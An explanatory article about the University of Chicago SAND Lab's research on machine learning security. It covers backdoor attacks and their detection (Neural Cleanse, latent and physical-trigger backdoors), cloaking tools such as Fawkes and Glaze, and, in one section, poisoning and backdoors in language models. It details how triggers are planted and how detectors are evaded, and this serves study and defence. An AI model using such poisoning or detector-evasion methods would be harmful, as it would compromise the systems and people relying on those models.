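# Students and collaborators of Haitao Zheng and Ben Zhao in machine learning security

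## The laboratory, its students and the ideas they work with

The SAND Lab (Security, Algorithms, Networking and Data) is a computer science research group at the University of Chicago. Haitao Zheng, who also goes by Heather, and Ben Zhao run the lab and advise its doctoral students together. It is best known for work on the security of machine learning, the practice of building software from examples instead of written rules. The lab has studied how someone can tamper with a machine learning system and how the system's owner can detect the tampering. More recently, it has used the same kind of tampering to help people protect their photographs and artwork from companies that train models on them. Bolun Wang, Yuanshun Yao, Emily Wenger and Shawn Shan led most of the papers the lab is known for while they were students there.

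Both professors came to machine learning security from other fields. Zheng received a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from the University of Maryland in 1999 and first became known for work in wireless networking. According to Zheng's University of Chicago profile, Zheng then spent six years at Bell Labs and Microsoft Research Asia and twelve at the University of California, Santa Barbara, before moving to Chicago in 2017. Zhao finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2004 and worked on peer-to-peer networks, online social networks and radio spectrum. He writes on his own University of Chicago profile that he has worked mostly on security and privacy in machine learning since 2016, so the turn to machine learning began slightly before the move. The two had founded the lab in Santa Barbara and brought it with them to Chicago, according to UChicago News' *UChicago computer science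 faculty bring in new expertise*, in which the S in SAND still stood for "Systems".

### Who worked on what

Wang's major paper, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), presented a way to find and remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model. Wang listed both Santa Barbara and Chicago as affiliations, which suggests a doctorate begun before the lab moved. Yao, the second author, then led *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019), which described a backdoor that lies dormant in a model until somebody else builds on that model.

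Wenger had worked for the US Department of Defense, according to the University of Texas' *Emily Wenger*, and was still a doctoral student at Chicago in September 2022. She led *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passananti and colleagues, 2020), a study of backdoors in face recognition that respond to real objects such as sunglasses. Shan took all three degrees at Chicago, according to Dartmouth's *Shawn Shan*. A University of Chicago profile from late 2023 or later lists Shan as a fourth-year doctoral student, so the doctorate began around 2020 at the earliest. By then, Shan was already the third author of *Neural Cleanse*.

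Shan is associated mainly with the protective tools, but shares credit for the first of them with Wenger. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020), which alters people's photographs to mislead face recognition, lists the two as co-first authors with equal contribution. Shan then led Glaze (2023), which protects artists from imitation. MIT Technology Review reports that Shan and both advisers decided to build it together and that Shan coded the algorithm. Nightshade, a related tool, followed in October 2023.

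The four people's work overlaps. A 2020 paper on catching attacks with deliberate "honeypot" weaknesses has Shan, Wenger and Wang as its first three authors. It is on the publication list of the Argus Lab, Wenger's present group at Duke University. Wenger is also the third author on Glaze.

Huiying Li co-wrote *Neural Cleanse*, the dormant-backdoor paper and *Fawkes*, and was the first author of Blacklight (2022), a defence against attackers who can only query a model and see its answers. The Facebook Research page *Huiying Li* describes her as working on both backdoor attacks and defences. She received her doctorate in 2023. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's page *Huiying Li* lists only Zheng as her adviser, but Li names both professors on her own page. Bimal Viswanath, at Virginia Tech, was the only *Neural Cleanse* author from outside the two universities that have housed the lab. Arjun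 Bhagoji and Josephine Passananti worked with Wenger on the original study of physical backdoors and on a 2022 sequel that searched existing image collections for usable trigger objects. Jenna Cryan was the second author of Glaze and had earlier worked with Wenger on attacks that use synthetic speech. Wenxin Ding was the second author, after Shan, of a 2022 paper about protecting a model after a thief has obtained a copy.

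### How a classifier learns, and how it learns the wrong thing

Most of these papers concern image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. A car might use one to read road signs, with "stop", "yield" and "speed limit" among its labels. Wang used much the same example in the slides for a talk on *Neural Cleanse*. The classifier is a neural network, a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function to the next layer. The first layer receives the pixels, and the last produces a score for every label. The classifier returns the label with the highest score. Even the small three-layer network for handwritten digits in Wang's slides has 25 million weights.

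Nobody sets those by hand. A training program runs labelled pictures through the network, measures with a loss function how far each answer falls from the correct label, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Then it does this again, many thousands of times. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $x_i$ for a picture and $y_i$ for its label, training looks for

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

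One public collection of German road signs, a standard test bed in this research, has about 39,200 training pictures in 43 classes and another 12,600 for testing. Good results on the test pictures show only that a network works on signs that resemble them, though a developer will usually conclude that it works in general. Nobody can try every possible image, as Wang pointed out, so nobody knows what the network does with the rest.

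To label a picture, the network converts it into a new list of numbers at every layer. The list at one of the later layers is the picture's feature vector, written $\Phi(x)$, and the space of all such lists is feature space. Training tends to put pictures with the same label close together in feature space. Two photographs of one stop sign, at noon and at dusk, may differ in nearly every pixel and still have similar feature vectors. The last layer then only has to draw boundaries between the clusters. A change too faint for a person to see can also move a picture a long way in feature space, and *Fawkes* depends on this.

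Data poisoning means changing some of the training data so that the trained model behaves differently. The attacker need not touch a single weight, because the training program does the work. Suppose someone takes pictures of stop, yield and no-entry signs, adds the same small sticker to each, labels them all "speed limit" and slips them into the training set. With $m$ such pictures $x'_j$ among $n$ clean ones, and $y_t$ standing for "speed limit", training now looks for

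$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta, x'_j, y_t).$$

The procedure does not distinguish the honest sum from the dishonest one. A network can make both small by classifying ordinary signs correctly and treating the sticker as overwhelming evidence of a speed limit. The fraction $m/(n+m)$ is the injection rate, a rough measure of how much access the attacker needs. Adding 4,000 stickered pictures to the German collection would give a rate of just over 9%.

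Those poisoned pictures carry false labels. Clean-label poisoning is much more constrained, because it changes only the pictures and keeps their labels true. People who post photographs of themselves online face this constraint, since they can edit the photographs but cannot pass them off as pictures of someone else.

The stickered signs have given the network a backdoor. Wang and colleagues define this as a hidden pattern trained into a network that produces unexpected behaviour if and only if a specific trigger is added to the input. Here the sticker is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target label. Backdoors are hard to notice because the network behaves as expected when the trigger is absent. One road-sign network that Wang and colleagues reported on still read 96.5% of clean signs correctly, a loss of about a third of a percentage point, but assigned the target label to 97.4% of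 inputs with the trigger.

The definition excludes ordinary poisoning and adversarial examples. If someone labels photographs of Barack Obama as Bill Gates, the model will confuse the two men, but there is no trigger, so Wang and colleagues count this as ordinary poisoning. An adversarial example is a picture altered to fool a model nobody has tampered with. In the basic form they discuss, the alteration is computed for one picture and fails on others, whereas the sticker works on any sign.

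Most organisations use transfer learning instead of training a large network from scratch. They take a "teacher" network that someone else has trained and adapt it into a "student" for their own task. Usually, they copy the first $N-1$ of the teacher's $N$ layers, add a final layer for the new labels, freeze the first $K$ layers and train only the rest. In one test by Yao and colleagues, the teacher classified German signs and the student American ones. The student had only about 3,700 training pictures in 17 classes, but it could keep six of the teacher's eight layers unchanged and retrain the last two. This saves much data and computing, but the student also inherits whatever the frozen layers do, including anything the teacher's supplier deliberately put there.

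### Threat models

How much these attacks matter depends on who can carry them out. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In the sign classifier example, a contractor who trains the whole network for a carmaker knows everything about it and can change any part of it, while a stranger who contributes pictures to a public collection has never seen the weights and controls only those pictures. Both may want the network to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Screening the contributed pictures could stop the stranger but not the contractor, who can add poisoned data afterwards.

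The lab's main papers differ a good deal on this point.

| Work | Attacker | Knows | Can change | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whoever trained the model or modified it later | The whole model | The training, or the finished model | Any input with the trigger gets the target label |
| Yao and colleagues | The supplier of a teacher model | The teacher, and which layers students will probably freeze | The teacher only | The trigger works in students that others build later |
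| Wenger and colleagues | Someone who can add training photographs | Neither the weights nor the architecture | Some photographs and their labels | A person wearing the object is taken for someone else |
| Shan and colleagues | A person posting photographs online | Some general face-recognition model | Their own photographs, but not the labels | A stranger's model fails to recognise them |

In the last row, the usual roles are reversed. Shan and colleagues explicitly call the users "attackers" and the companies tracking them "targets". The mathematics is still that of poisoning, but here the target has more power than the attacker. The tracker has large computing resources and photographs scraped from the web, while the user has a laptop.

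A threat model also includes the defender's assumptions. Wang and colleagues assume the defender has the finished network, some correctly labelled pictures and enough computing power to run tests, but not the attacker's poisoned pictures. They also assume that most labels are free of backdoors, which their detection method requires because it looks for the one label that behaves differently from the others.

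Writing the assumptions down lets a reader check them against the results. Wenger and colleagues chose physical triggers because digital ones require an attacker who can edit images inside the running system, which they considered a strong assumption. That seems right. But their threat model also assumes a "small number" of poisoned samples, and their face-recognition attacks needed to poison 15–25% of the training data. That much influence over a training set seems more plausible for a small private system than for a large one. Shan and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their protection, which relies on users altering most of the photographs of themselves online, even though friends, employers and newspapers post photographs too.

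### A way of working

The papers suggest that the researchers share a common approach. They assume attackers with realistic powers, turn attack techniques into protection for people who have little say over a model, release the result as working software, and study the people who use it. This is an outsider's description, and the evidence for it is uneven.

The clearest support comes from Zhao's recent account of the lab in the abstract for his talk on 30 September 2026, published in IEEE's announcement, *Protecting Human Creators from Generative AI*. He argues that researchers are responsible for both their results and how others deploy them. He describes about four years of work on protecting "those most vulnerable to harms produced by generative AI", and a research agenda "driven by stakeholders", including artists and other creators, legislators, unions and lawyers.

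Others in the lab have described their work in similar terms. Wenger called her subject "data agency", the ability to know and control whether and how machine learning systems use one's data. Shan wrote about helping people "fight back" against unethical AI. The summary of Zheng's 2025 talk in TEDxChicago's *Dr. Heather Zheng* describes invisible changes to digital content as a way of "rebalancing power dynamics".

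The lab's interest in live systems and ordinary users is older than its interest in machine learning. In 2016 the group showed that fake "ghost riders" in the navigation app Waze could track real drivers, and then worked with Waze and its owner, Google, on a fix. Zhao told UChicago News the following year that the lab looked for problems with "direct applicability to a large slice of the population", and that working with companies had been largely good for both sides. *Fawkes* has a different relation to companies, because it is meant to work against the wishes of whoever is training the model.

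The early backdoor papers only partly fit the description. *Neural Cleanse* has public code, but it protects someone who has obtained a trained model and wants to use it, very possibly a company. The paper on dormant backdoors mostly presents an attack, and tests four possible defences at the end. Protection for people with no control over the model began with *Fawkes* in 2020. Zhao gave his account well after Glaze had made the lab famous, so it is better evidence of how he sees the work now than of what guided it in 2019.

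Zhao also has a stake in the argument. His LightBox Expo speaker biography, *Ben Y. Zhao*, puts downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at more than 13 million. It says that he founded a nonprofit for human creativity and ethical AI, works with state legislators in California and Illinois, and serves as a technical expert in class actions over AI, including one against Anthropic. This work brings him close to the people the tools are for, but it also makes him an advocate, so his statements about how well the tools work should be read alongside outside tests.

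## Backdoors in neural networks: Bolun Wang, Yuanshun Yao and Emily Wenger, 2018–2022

Before turning to backdoors, Bolun Wang studied a weakness that transfer learning creates even in models nobody has tampered with. Anyone can download and study a popular teacher network. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) showed that this helps an attacker fool students built from that network, even without seeing their weights. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat until the last layer frozen during the student's training gives almost the same output as it does for a dog. The later layers receive only that output, so the student will probably answer "dog" however its owner trained them. The attacker does all the computing on the teacher and sends the student a single picture. The team tested the attack on faces, irises, road signs and flowers, and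 proposed a defence that also hides which teacher a student came from.

### How Neural Cleanse finds a trigger

The owner of a network that may contain a backdoor does not know whether a trigger exists, what it looks like, or which label it leads to. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, uses one search to address all three questions.

They reasoned that a backdoor is a shortcut. To make an honest network read every sign as a speed limit, someone would have to paint over a good part of each picture. With a backdoor in place, a small sticker is enough. Write $\delta_i$ for the size of the smallest single change that sends every picture to label $i$. If the attacker has trained in a trigger $T$ for label $t$, then

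$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i \neq t} \delta_i.$$

The left-hand inequality follows almost from logic alone, since the trigger is itself one such change and the smallest one cannot be bigger. The right-hand inequality is less certain because it assumes that the attacker kept the trigger small and that no label without a backdoor has a shortcut of its own.

To estimate $\delta_t$, the program looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it with the pattern's colour. For each label $t$, the program solves

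$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \ell\big(y_t,\, f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over the owner's clean pictures $x$, where $f$ is the network. The first term falls as more of the altered pictures receive label $t$. The second falls as the mask shrinks. The program adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it goes, so that the change still works on more than 99% of the pictures. This is ordinary training turned around: the network's weights stay fixed and the picture changes.

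The result is one mask size per label, and the owner has to decide whether any of them is suspiciously small. Take a network with ten labels and mask sizes 95, 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103, 105 and 20. The median is 99.5. The distances from it run from 0.5 to 79.5, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 2.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes this comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. The last label scores

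$$\frac{|20-99.5|}{1.4826\times 2.5}\approx 21$$

against a threshold of 2. Using medians matters here. With the mean and the standard deviation, the small mask would distort the yardstick used to judge it, and would score only about 3.

Wang and colleagues tested six real networks with backdoors. They made four with BadNets, an existing method that poisons the training data, and used a white square covering about 1% of the picture as the trigger. The other two came from the inventors of the Trojan Attack, which designs a trigger to excite particular neurons, and had triggers covering 7%. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. The program found the right label every time, but in the YouTube face network it also flagged 23 clean labels. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, it would flag about 2.3% of clean labels by chance, or 29 of that network's 1,283.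 Oddly, it flagged none in the clean version of the same network.

The search is slow when there are many labels. It took 5.2 hours on the YouTube network, which the team cut to 1.3 hours by abandoning unpromising labels early.

The program also does not necessarily recover the attacker's trigger. In the road-sign network, it found a pattern of size 14.7 in the same corner as the original 16-pixel square. In one Trojan network, it found a pattern of size 311 in a different place from the original, which measured 3,481. Both patterns it found set off the backdoor, but their differences from the original triggers affect how well the repairs work.

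Wang and colleagues tried three defenses. A filter monitors the neurons that react most strongly to the recovered trigger and rejects pictures that activate them. When set to reject 5% of clean pictures, it missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered ones in the BadNets networks, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan networks. Pruning disables those neurons. Removing 30% of the neurons in one layer of the road-sign network nearly eliminated the attack and lowered accuracy by five percentage points. In the Trojan Square network, the same pruning mostly disabled the recovered trigger, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

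Unlearning did best. The team stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of a small clean sample, kept the true labels and trained the network for one more pass. (Yao later worked on unlearning in language models.)

| Network | Labels | Attack success, before and after unlearning | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 99.9% → 0.6% | 98.5% → 97.7% |
| German road signs | 43 | 97.4% → 0.1% | 96.5% → 92.9% |
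| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 97.2% → 6.7% | 97.5% → 97.9% |
| Public figures' faces | 65 | 97.0% → 6.1% | 95.7% → 97.4% |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 99.9% → 3.7% | 70.8% → 79.2% |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 97.6% → 0.0% | 71.4% → 78.8% |

Extra training on clean pictures alone left the four BadNets backdoors working more than 93% of the time, so the recovered trigger clearly mattered for removing them. It mattered much less for the Trojan networks, where training on clean pictures alone cut the attack success rate to 10.9% in one and zero in the other.

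Wang and colleagues also looked for ways around their own method. It could no longer pick out the infected label when the trigger, a white square, was larger than 14 by 14 pixels on a 32-by-32 image of a road sign, about 19% of the picture. When more than eight of the 43 labels had backdoors, the backdoors made one another hard to detect. A model with nine triggers for one label needed three rounds of detection and repair. Detecting a trigger that works only on certain kinds of picture requires searching over pairs of labels, which they did successfully on handwritten digits but did not evaluate in detail.

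### Backdoors that wait for their label

A latent backdoor avoids the search more simply, because at first there is no target label to find. Yao and colleagues give the example of a teacher network that recognises celebrities. The attacker wants to impersonate someone else, such as an employee of a company that will later adapt the network to recognise its own staff. An ordinary backdoor would need a label for that person, which the teacher network does not yet have.

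Yao instead connected the trigger to the target's features. In a layer of the infected teacher that students will probably freeze, a picture with the trigger produces much the same internal values as a photograph of the target. The teacher has no output for that person, so Neural Cleanse can test every label in the teacher without testing the target. The company completes the backdoor itself when it adds the employee as a label and trains its last layers to recognise that person's features. The attacker must guess which layers the company will freeze. This is not difficult, because suppliers usually recommend a setting, and tutorials from Google and Facebook at the time suggested retraining only the last layer.

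With at most 50 pictures of the target, the backdoor worked in the student model on 96.6% of triggered handwritten digits and on every triggered picture in the road-sign, face and iris tests. With a single picture, average success ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces. The team then tried images it had collected outside the test datasets. With phone photographs of American stop signs, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. With irises cropped from online headshots, it succeeded 90.8% of the time against a system trained on eight volunteers from the lab. In a scenario about a future president, the researchers planted backdoors for nine politicians at once, and the attack still succeeded 60% of the time.

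Yao and colleagues describe infected student models as about as accurate as clean ones. That holds for three of the four main tests, but the face recognition model's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 91.8%. The loss is big enough to notice, though only by a customer who has a clean copy of the teacher model for comparison.

A student model's owner can run Neural Cleanse on it, because the target label now exists there. When Yao and colleagues did so, the pattern it recovered differed significantly from the real trigger. They suspected that a search running from pixels to final labels misses manipulation that ends at a layer in between. Blurring the input brought attack success below 20%, but by then accuracy had fallen below 65%. Retraining any layer earlier than the one the attacker had used cut attack success to zero. However, the student's owner does not know which layer that is, and retraining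 more of the network takes more data. Organisations with enough data to retrain every layer have the least need of a teacher. Yao and colleagues therefore suggested that the owner attack the downloaded teacher to find the earliest layer where a backdoor could work, then retrain from that layer.

### Sunglasses, bandanas and stickers

Most of the triggers so far were patterns added to pictures digitally. For their study of physical triggers, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021, Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, with and without seven everyday objects. They took 3,205 pictures, 2,670 of them with an object. They then adapted three standard face-recognition networks to the volunteers, using training data in which a quarter of the pictures were poisoned, and used each volunteer in turn as the target.

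| Object | Attack success: VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet | Backdoored networks that Neural Cleanse flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% | 60% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% | 10% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% | 0% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% | 0% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% | 30% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% | 0% |
| Earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% | not tested |

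Earrings were the only trigger that did not work well. Their 85% success rate in DenseNet overstates their effectiveness, because that network's accuracy on ordinary photographs had dropped to 63%. Wenger and colleagues found that the networks rely mainly on the middle of the face and little on its edges. Success rose to 99% when they digitally moved the earrings onto the face, and fell from 99% to 81% when they moved sunglasses off it. Size does not explain the earrings' poor results, since the tattoos were about as small and worked well.

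They also tested weaker attackers. In one test, the attacker controlled the pictures of only ten people out of 75 and chose a target among the other 65. Sunglasses still worked every time, and white tape worked 68% of the time. In another, the attacker had no photographs of people wearing the object and pasted sunglasses or bandanas onto existing pictures. Real sunglasses and bandanas then activated the backdoor about as well as pasted ones, so the attack takes much less work.

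The last column of the table shows that the lab's own defence, Neural Cleanse, did poorly. Trigger size may partly explain this. These networks had only ten labels, and in Wang's tests on ten digits, Neural Cleanse could find triggers covering at most 18% of the picture. A bandana may well cover more than that. But the tattoos are small, and Neural Cleanse still flagged none of the networks with a tattoo backdoor.

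Three defences from other groups also failed. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering search the training data for pictures that produce unusual activity inside the network. Spectral Signatures found only 41–45% of the poisoned pictures, and removing those and retraining reduced attack success by less than two percentage points. Activation Clustering found about half, with a false positive rate of 58–74%. STRIP blends each incoming picture with clean ones and checks whether the label stays the same. It caught between 11% and 41% of pictures with triggers, because a tattoo, unlike a bright block of pixels, fades in the blend. Wenger and colleagues suggest that a network may already represent real objects in its feature space, so they do not stand out as an artificial pattern does. The tests used ten volunteers and small networks, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a large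 system, but the failure of four quite different defences is harder to dismiss.

Collecting those photographs took months, which discouraged other researchers from testing physical triggers. In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (NeurIPS 2022), Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead used large public collections, which already contain many pictures with two objects in them. If a researcher relabels pictures of a table with a pencil on it as "chair", the pencil becomes a trigger. The team represented each collection as a graph, with a point for every kind of object and a line between any two that appear together, weighted by how often they do. A good trigger is a well-connected point whose neighbours seldom appear with one another. In the Open Images collection, jeans could be used to make a network misclassify scarves, skateboards, guitars, high heels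 and motorcycles, among other things. Networks trained on such sets behaved like those trained on hand-made ones, and the team released the code. The collections are not dangerous as they stand, because the pictures still need false labels.

### Planting a backdoor on purpose

In the 2020 honeypot defence, Shan, Wenger, Wang and colleagues trained backdoors into a network to protect it from adversarial examples. An attacker computing an adversarial example searches for the easiest way to make the network give the wrong label, and the backdoor provides one. The resulting image then has a feature vector similar to the backdoor trigger's, which the defender knows and can check for.

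Nicholas Carlini, known for breaking defences of this kind, soon defeated the baseline version with an attack that kept the pictures' distortion within the original limits and reduced the detection rate to zero. He called it a partial break, because the team had amended the defence in its published paper to counter the attack. An attacker who knows about the bait can look for ways to avoid it, so the defence depends partly on how much the defender can keep secret.

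### Later tests of the small-trigger assumption

Later attacks evaded Neural Cleanse mainly by violating one of its two assumptions. The formula searches for one fixed mask and pattern that works on every picture. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, a Rutgers University paper, Zhenting Wang, Mei and colleagues point out that this excludes triggers such as a change of artistic style, which alters every pixel and affects each picture differently. No small patch can reproduce that change, so the target label's mask may be of ordinary size. In tests reported in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), Neural Cleanse likewise found none of the true triggers. Attack designers have an interest in seeing the defence fail, and the program performs poorly with the wrong settings, but the result agrees with what Yao and Wenger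 had already found.

The other assumption was that clean labels have no shortcuts. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao and colleagues (2022) examined 56 ordinary networks downloaded from the internet and found 315 weaknesses that an attacker could exploit just like a planted backdoor. Existing scanners could detect at most 65 of them. They call these weaknesses "natural backdoors", but unlike Wenger's relabelled jeans and pencils, they arise in normal training. An unusually small mask is therefore a better reason to repair a network than to accuse its supplier. Bolun Wang and colleagues had likewise regarded their 23 false alarms as useful warnings about vulnerable labels.

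### From pictures to language models

Neural Cleanse does not transfer easily to language models. It searches for a trigger by changing pixels slightly and checking whether that helps, but words cannot be changed in small steps. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $3\times10^{23}$ possible five-token triggers. Much as with Yao's teacher networks, the owner also has no short list of targets to check, because a language model produces text instead of choosing from a list of labels.

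Poisoning a language model seems to take less poisoned data than many people assumed. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size of model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered more than the injection rate, which is their share of the training data. Shan's Nightshade, which uses poisoning to protect artists, also relies on a small number of poisoned samples. The trigger in the 2025 study only made the models produce gibberish, and the models were much smaller than today's leading systems, so 250 documents may not be enough for a subtler backdoor or a larger model.

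Recent detection methods make the search manageable by starting from text the model produces rather than from the trigger. BAIT, which Guangyu Shen and colleagues presented in 2025, looks for the attacker's target text. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence will tend to complete it with unusual confidence once it has the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries possible first words after many ordinary prompts and looks for a continuation that recurs. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published in February 2026, researchers at Microsoft relied on the fact that language models tend to memorise poisoned examples. They prompted suspect models to reproduce fragments of their training data, then searched those fragments for text that behaved like a trigger. Both methods suit backdoors with a predictable output. They would have much less to detect if a trigger made a model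 write slightly insecure code that differed each time.

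## Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade: Shawn Shan and colleagues since 2020

The sticker on a stop sign works because a network learns from whatever pictures it is trained on. Fawkes uses this weakness to help people who post photos of themselves. When Shan and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2020, Clearview AI had recently become known for collecting more than 3 billion online photos without consent to build a face-recognition system. Although the people in those photos could not change Clearview's software, they could alter any photos they posted later.

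### How a cloak works

Suppose Alice wants to post a photograph $x$. Fawkes takes a photograph $x_T$ of a different person and looks for a small change $\delta$, the cloak, that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\, \Phi(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| < \rho.$$

Here $\Phi$ gives a picture's feature vector, $\mathrm{Dist}$ is the distance between two such vectors, $|\delta|$ measures how different the altered photo looks to a person, and $\rho$ is the largest difference Alice will accept. The photo still looks like Alice to her friends, but the features a network extracts from it are close to the other person's. If a company trains a recogniser on these photos, the recogniser associates Alice with the wrong part of feature space. When a street camera later takes an ordinary picture of her, its features are in her original part of that space, and the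 recogniser gives the name of whoever is now nearest.

The team first considered pushing Alice's features as far as possible from the originals, but aiming them at a real person's features makes the search faster and avoids extreme values that would give the cloak away. The company's recogniser need not be able to identify this other person, but it must be able to identify enough people to confuse Alice with. Cloaks worked 68% of the time when the recogniser could identify only two people, and more than 99% when it could identify more than six.

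Alice cannot see the company's network, so she has to compute her cloaks on another one. At first, cloaks computed on one network lost much of their effect on another. The team then computed them on a network it had trained to resist small changes to its input, and these cloaks protected users at least 95% of the time in every combination of networks it tried.

The team tested the cloaks on three commercial services by uploading 50 cloaked photos of one co-author to each and then having it try to identify the same person in 32 uncloaked photos. The basic cloaks prevented recognition every time on Microsoft's service, 34% of the time on Amazon's and never on Face++, a Chinese system. The improved cloaks worked every time on all three, though the test covered only one person.

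Uncloaked photos are a bigger problem. Once they made up more than 15% of Alice's pictures in the training set, protection fell below 39%. Shan and colleagues suggested that she open a second account under another name and fill it with pictures of someone else, cloaked to resemble her real features. The recogniser then associates two names with the same region of feature space. This is a lot of work for an ordinary user, but it kept protection above 87% with up to 31% of her photos uncloaked, provided Alice knew which network the company used. When she knew only that it was one of four, average protection was just above 65%.

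### Why a new version cannot protect old photos

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argued that no tool of this kind can work for long, because Alice has to commit to a cloak when she posts the photo. The company can keep the photo and choose its training method later, or wait for a better one, so her cloak has to defeat every future recogniser.

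Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this on photos of 530 celebrities. Fawkes and a similar tool called LowKey raised an ordinary recogniser's error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%. The researchers then trained a recogniser on cloaked and uncloaked photos of other people, and it made no more errors on protected users than on anyone else. A separate program identified cloaked photos with 99.8% precision and recall.

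Companies that knew nothing about Fawkes could also defeat it. The original version, 0.3, had 500,000 downloads by April 2021, but it substantially raised errors in only one of the recognisers tested, the one it was designed against. Version 1.0, released that month, worked against several established recognisers but failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. Upgrading did not help people who had already posted photos. When half of a user's pictures had the old cloak and half the new one, the error rate was only 6% for a recogniser that version 1.0 could otherwise defeat completely. These findings do not contradict the Chicago team's results on three commercial services, but they show that those results can't be assumed to hold for other services.

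Shan and colleagues had conceded in 2020 that a later workaround could expose photos that were already cloaked, and they expected cloaks to improve along with recognisers. Version 1.0 was one such improvement. However, faces change slowly, and a recogniser trained on someone at 20 can still identify them at 30. A company could ignore every photo posted since Fawkes appeared and use only older ones. The design of Fawkes does not address this, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that people need legislation instead.

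Wenger, Shan, Zheng and Zhao surveyed tools against face recognition in 2023. They followed a recognition system through its stages, from collecting pictures to matching a new face, and compared the tools that interfere with each stage. The objection to Fawkes does not apply to every tool. As Radiya-Dixit and colleagues themselves point out, someone who changes their appearance in front of a camera can adapt to a recogniser already in use.

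### Glaze: hiding a style

The idea of protecting art came from Kim Van Deun, an artist who had found Fawkes while looking for a way to protect photos of herself. She emailed the lab to ask whether it could do the same for her art, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*. By late 2022, anyone could download about 20 works by an artist and fine-tune an open image generator, or train it a little further, to imitate the artist's style. The extra training took under 20 minutes on an inexpensive graphics card.

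Fawkes did poorly on art. A face recogniser's features mostly describe identity, but an image generator has to rebuild whole pictures from its features, so they also describe objects, positions and colours. A cloak that shifts all of these at once has little effect on style. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by having a computer repaint each artwork in a different style $T$, such as Van Gogh's, while keeping its subject. If $\Omega(x,T)$ is the repainted picture, the cloak solves

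$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\, \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| < p.$$

Glaze uses the same formula as Fawkes, except for the target. The original artwork and the target image show the same scene, so the search concentrates on style. A generator fine-tuned on the cloaked works learns a blend of the artist's style and the target style.

The team surveyed 1,156 artists and gave 151 of them a longer follow-up. More than 95% posted their work online, and 53% of those had removed some of it or expected to. The artists also judged Glaze, since no formula can reliably measure whether a picture captures someone's style. They compared four imitations with four originals for each attempt to copy a style. With Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, they rated the protection successful in 93–94% of cases, compared with under 5% when the artist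 had not used Glaze. About 92% were willing to post work with the standard cloak, and a third would accept a clearly visible one.

Glaze also worked much better than Fawkes when some images were unprotected. When only a quarter of an artist's pictures had cloaks, the success rating was still 87.2%. Shan and colleagues explained that a facial recogniser either identifies a person or does not, whereas any change in what an image generator learns affects its pictures. For the same reason, they expected Glaze to withstand the retraining that had defeated Fawkes. In their test, retraining weakened the cloaks but also made the imitations worse, and artists still rated the protection successful more than 88% of the time.

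These ratings probably overstate somewhat how well Glaze works. Artists counted an ugly imitation as a success for the tool, even if the style was roughly right. The team also recruited the artists through professional networks, including an association that was raising money to fight AI art.

### Tests of Glaze by other researchers

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. Their co-authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had also worked on the paper about Fawkes. The team imitated five historical and five contemporary artists, and asked paid online workers to compare each imitation made from protected art with one made from unprotected art. Workers should prefer the imitation made from protected art about half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if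 it worked perfectly.

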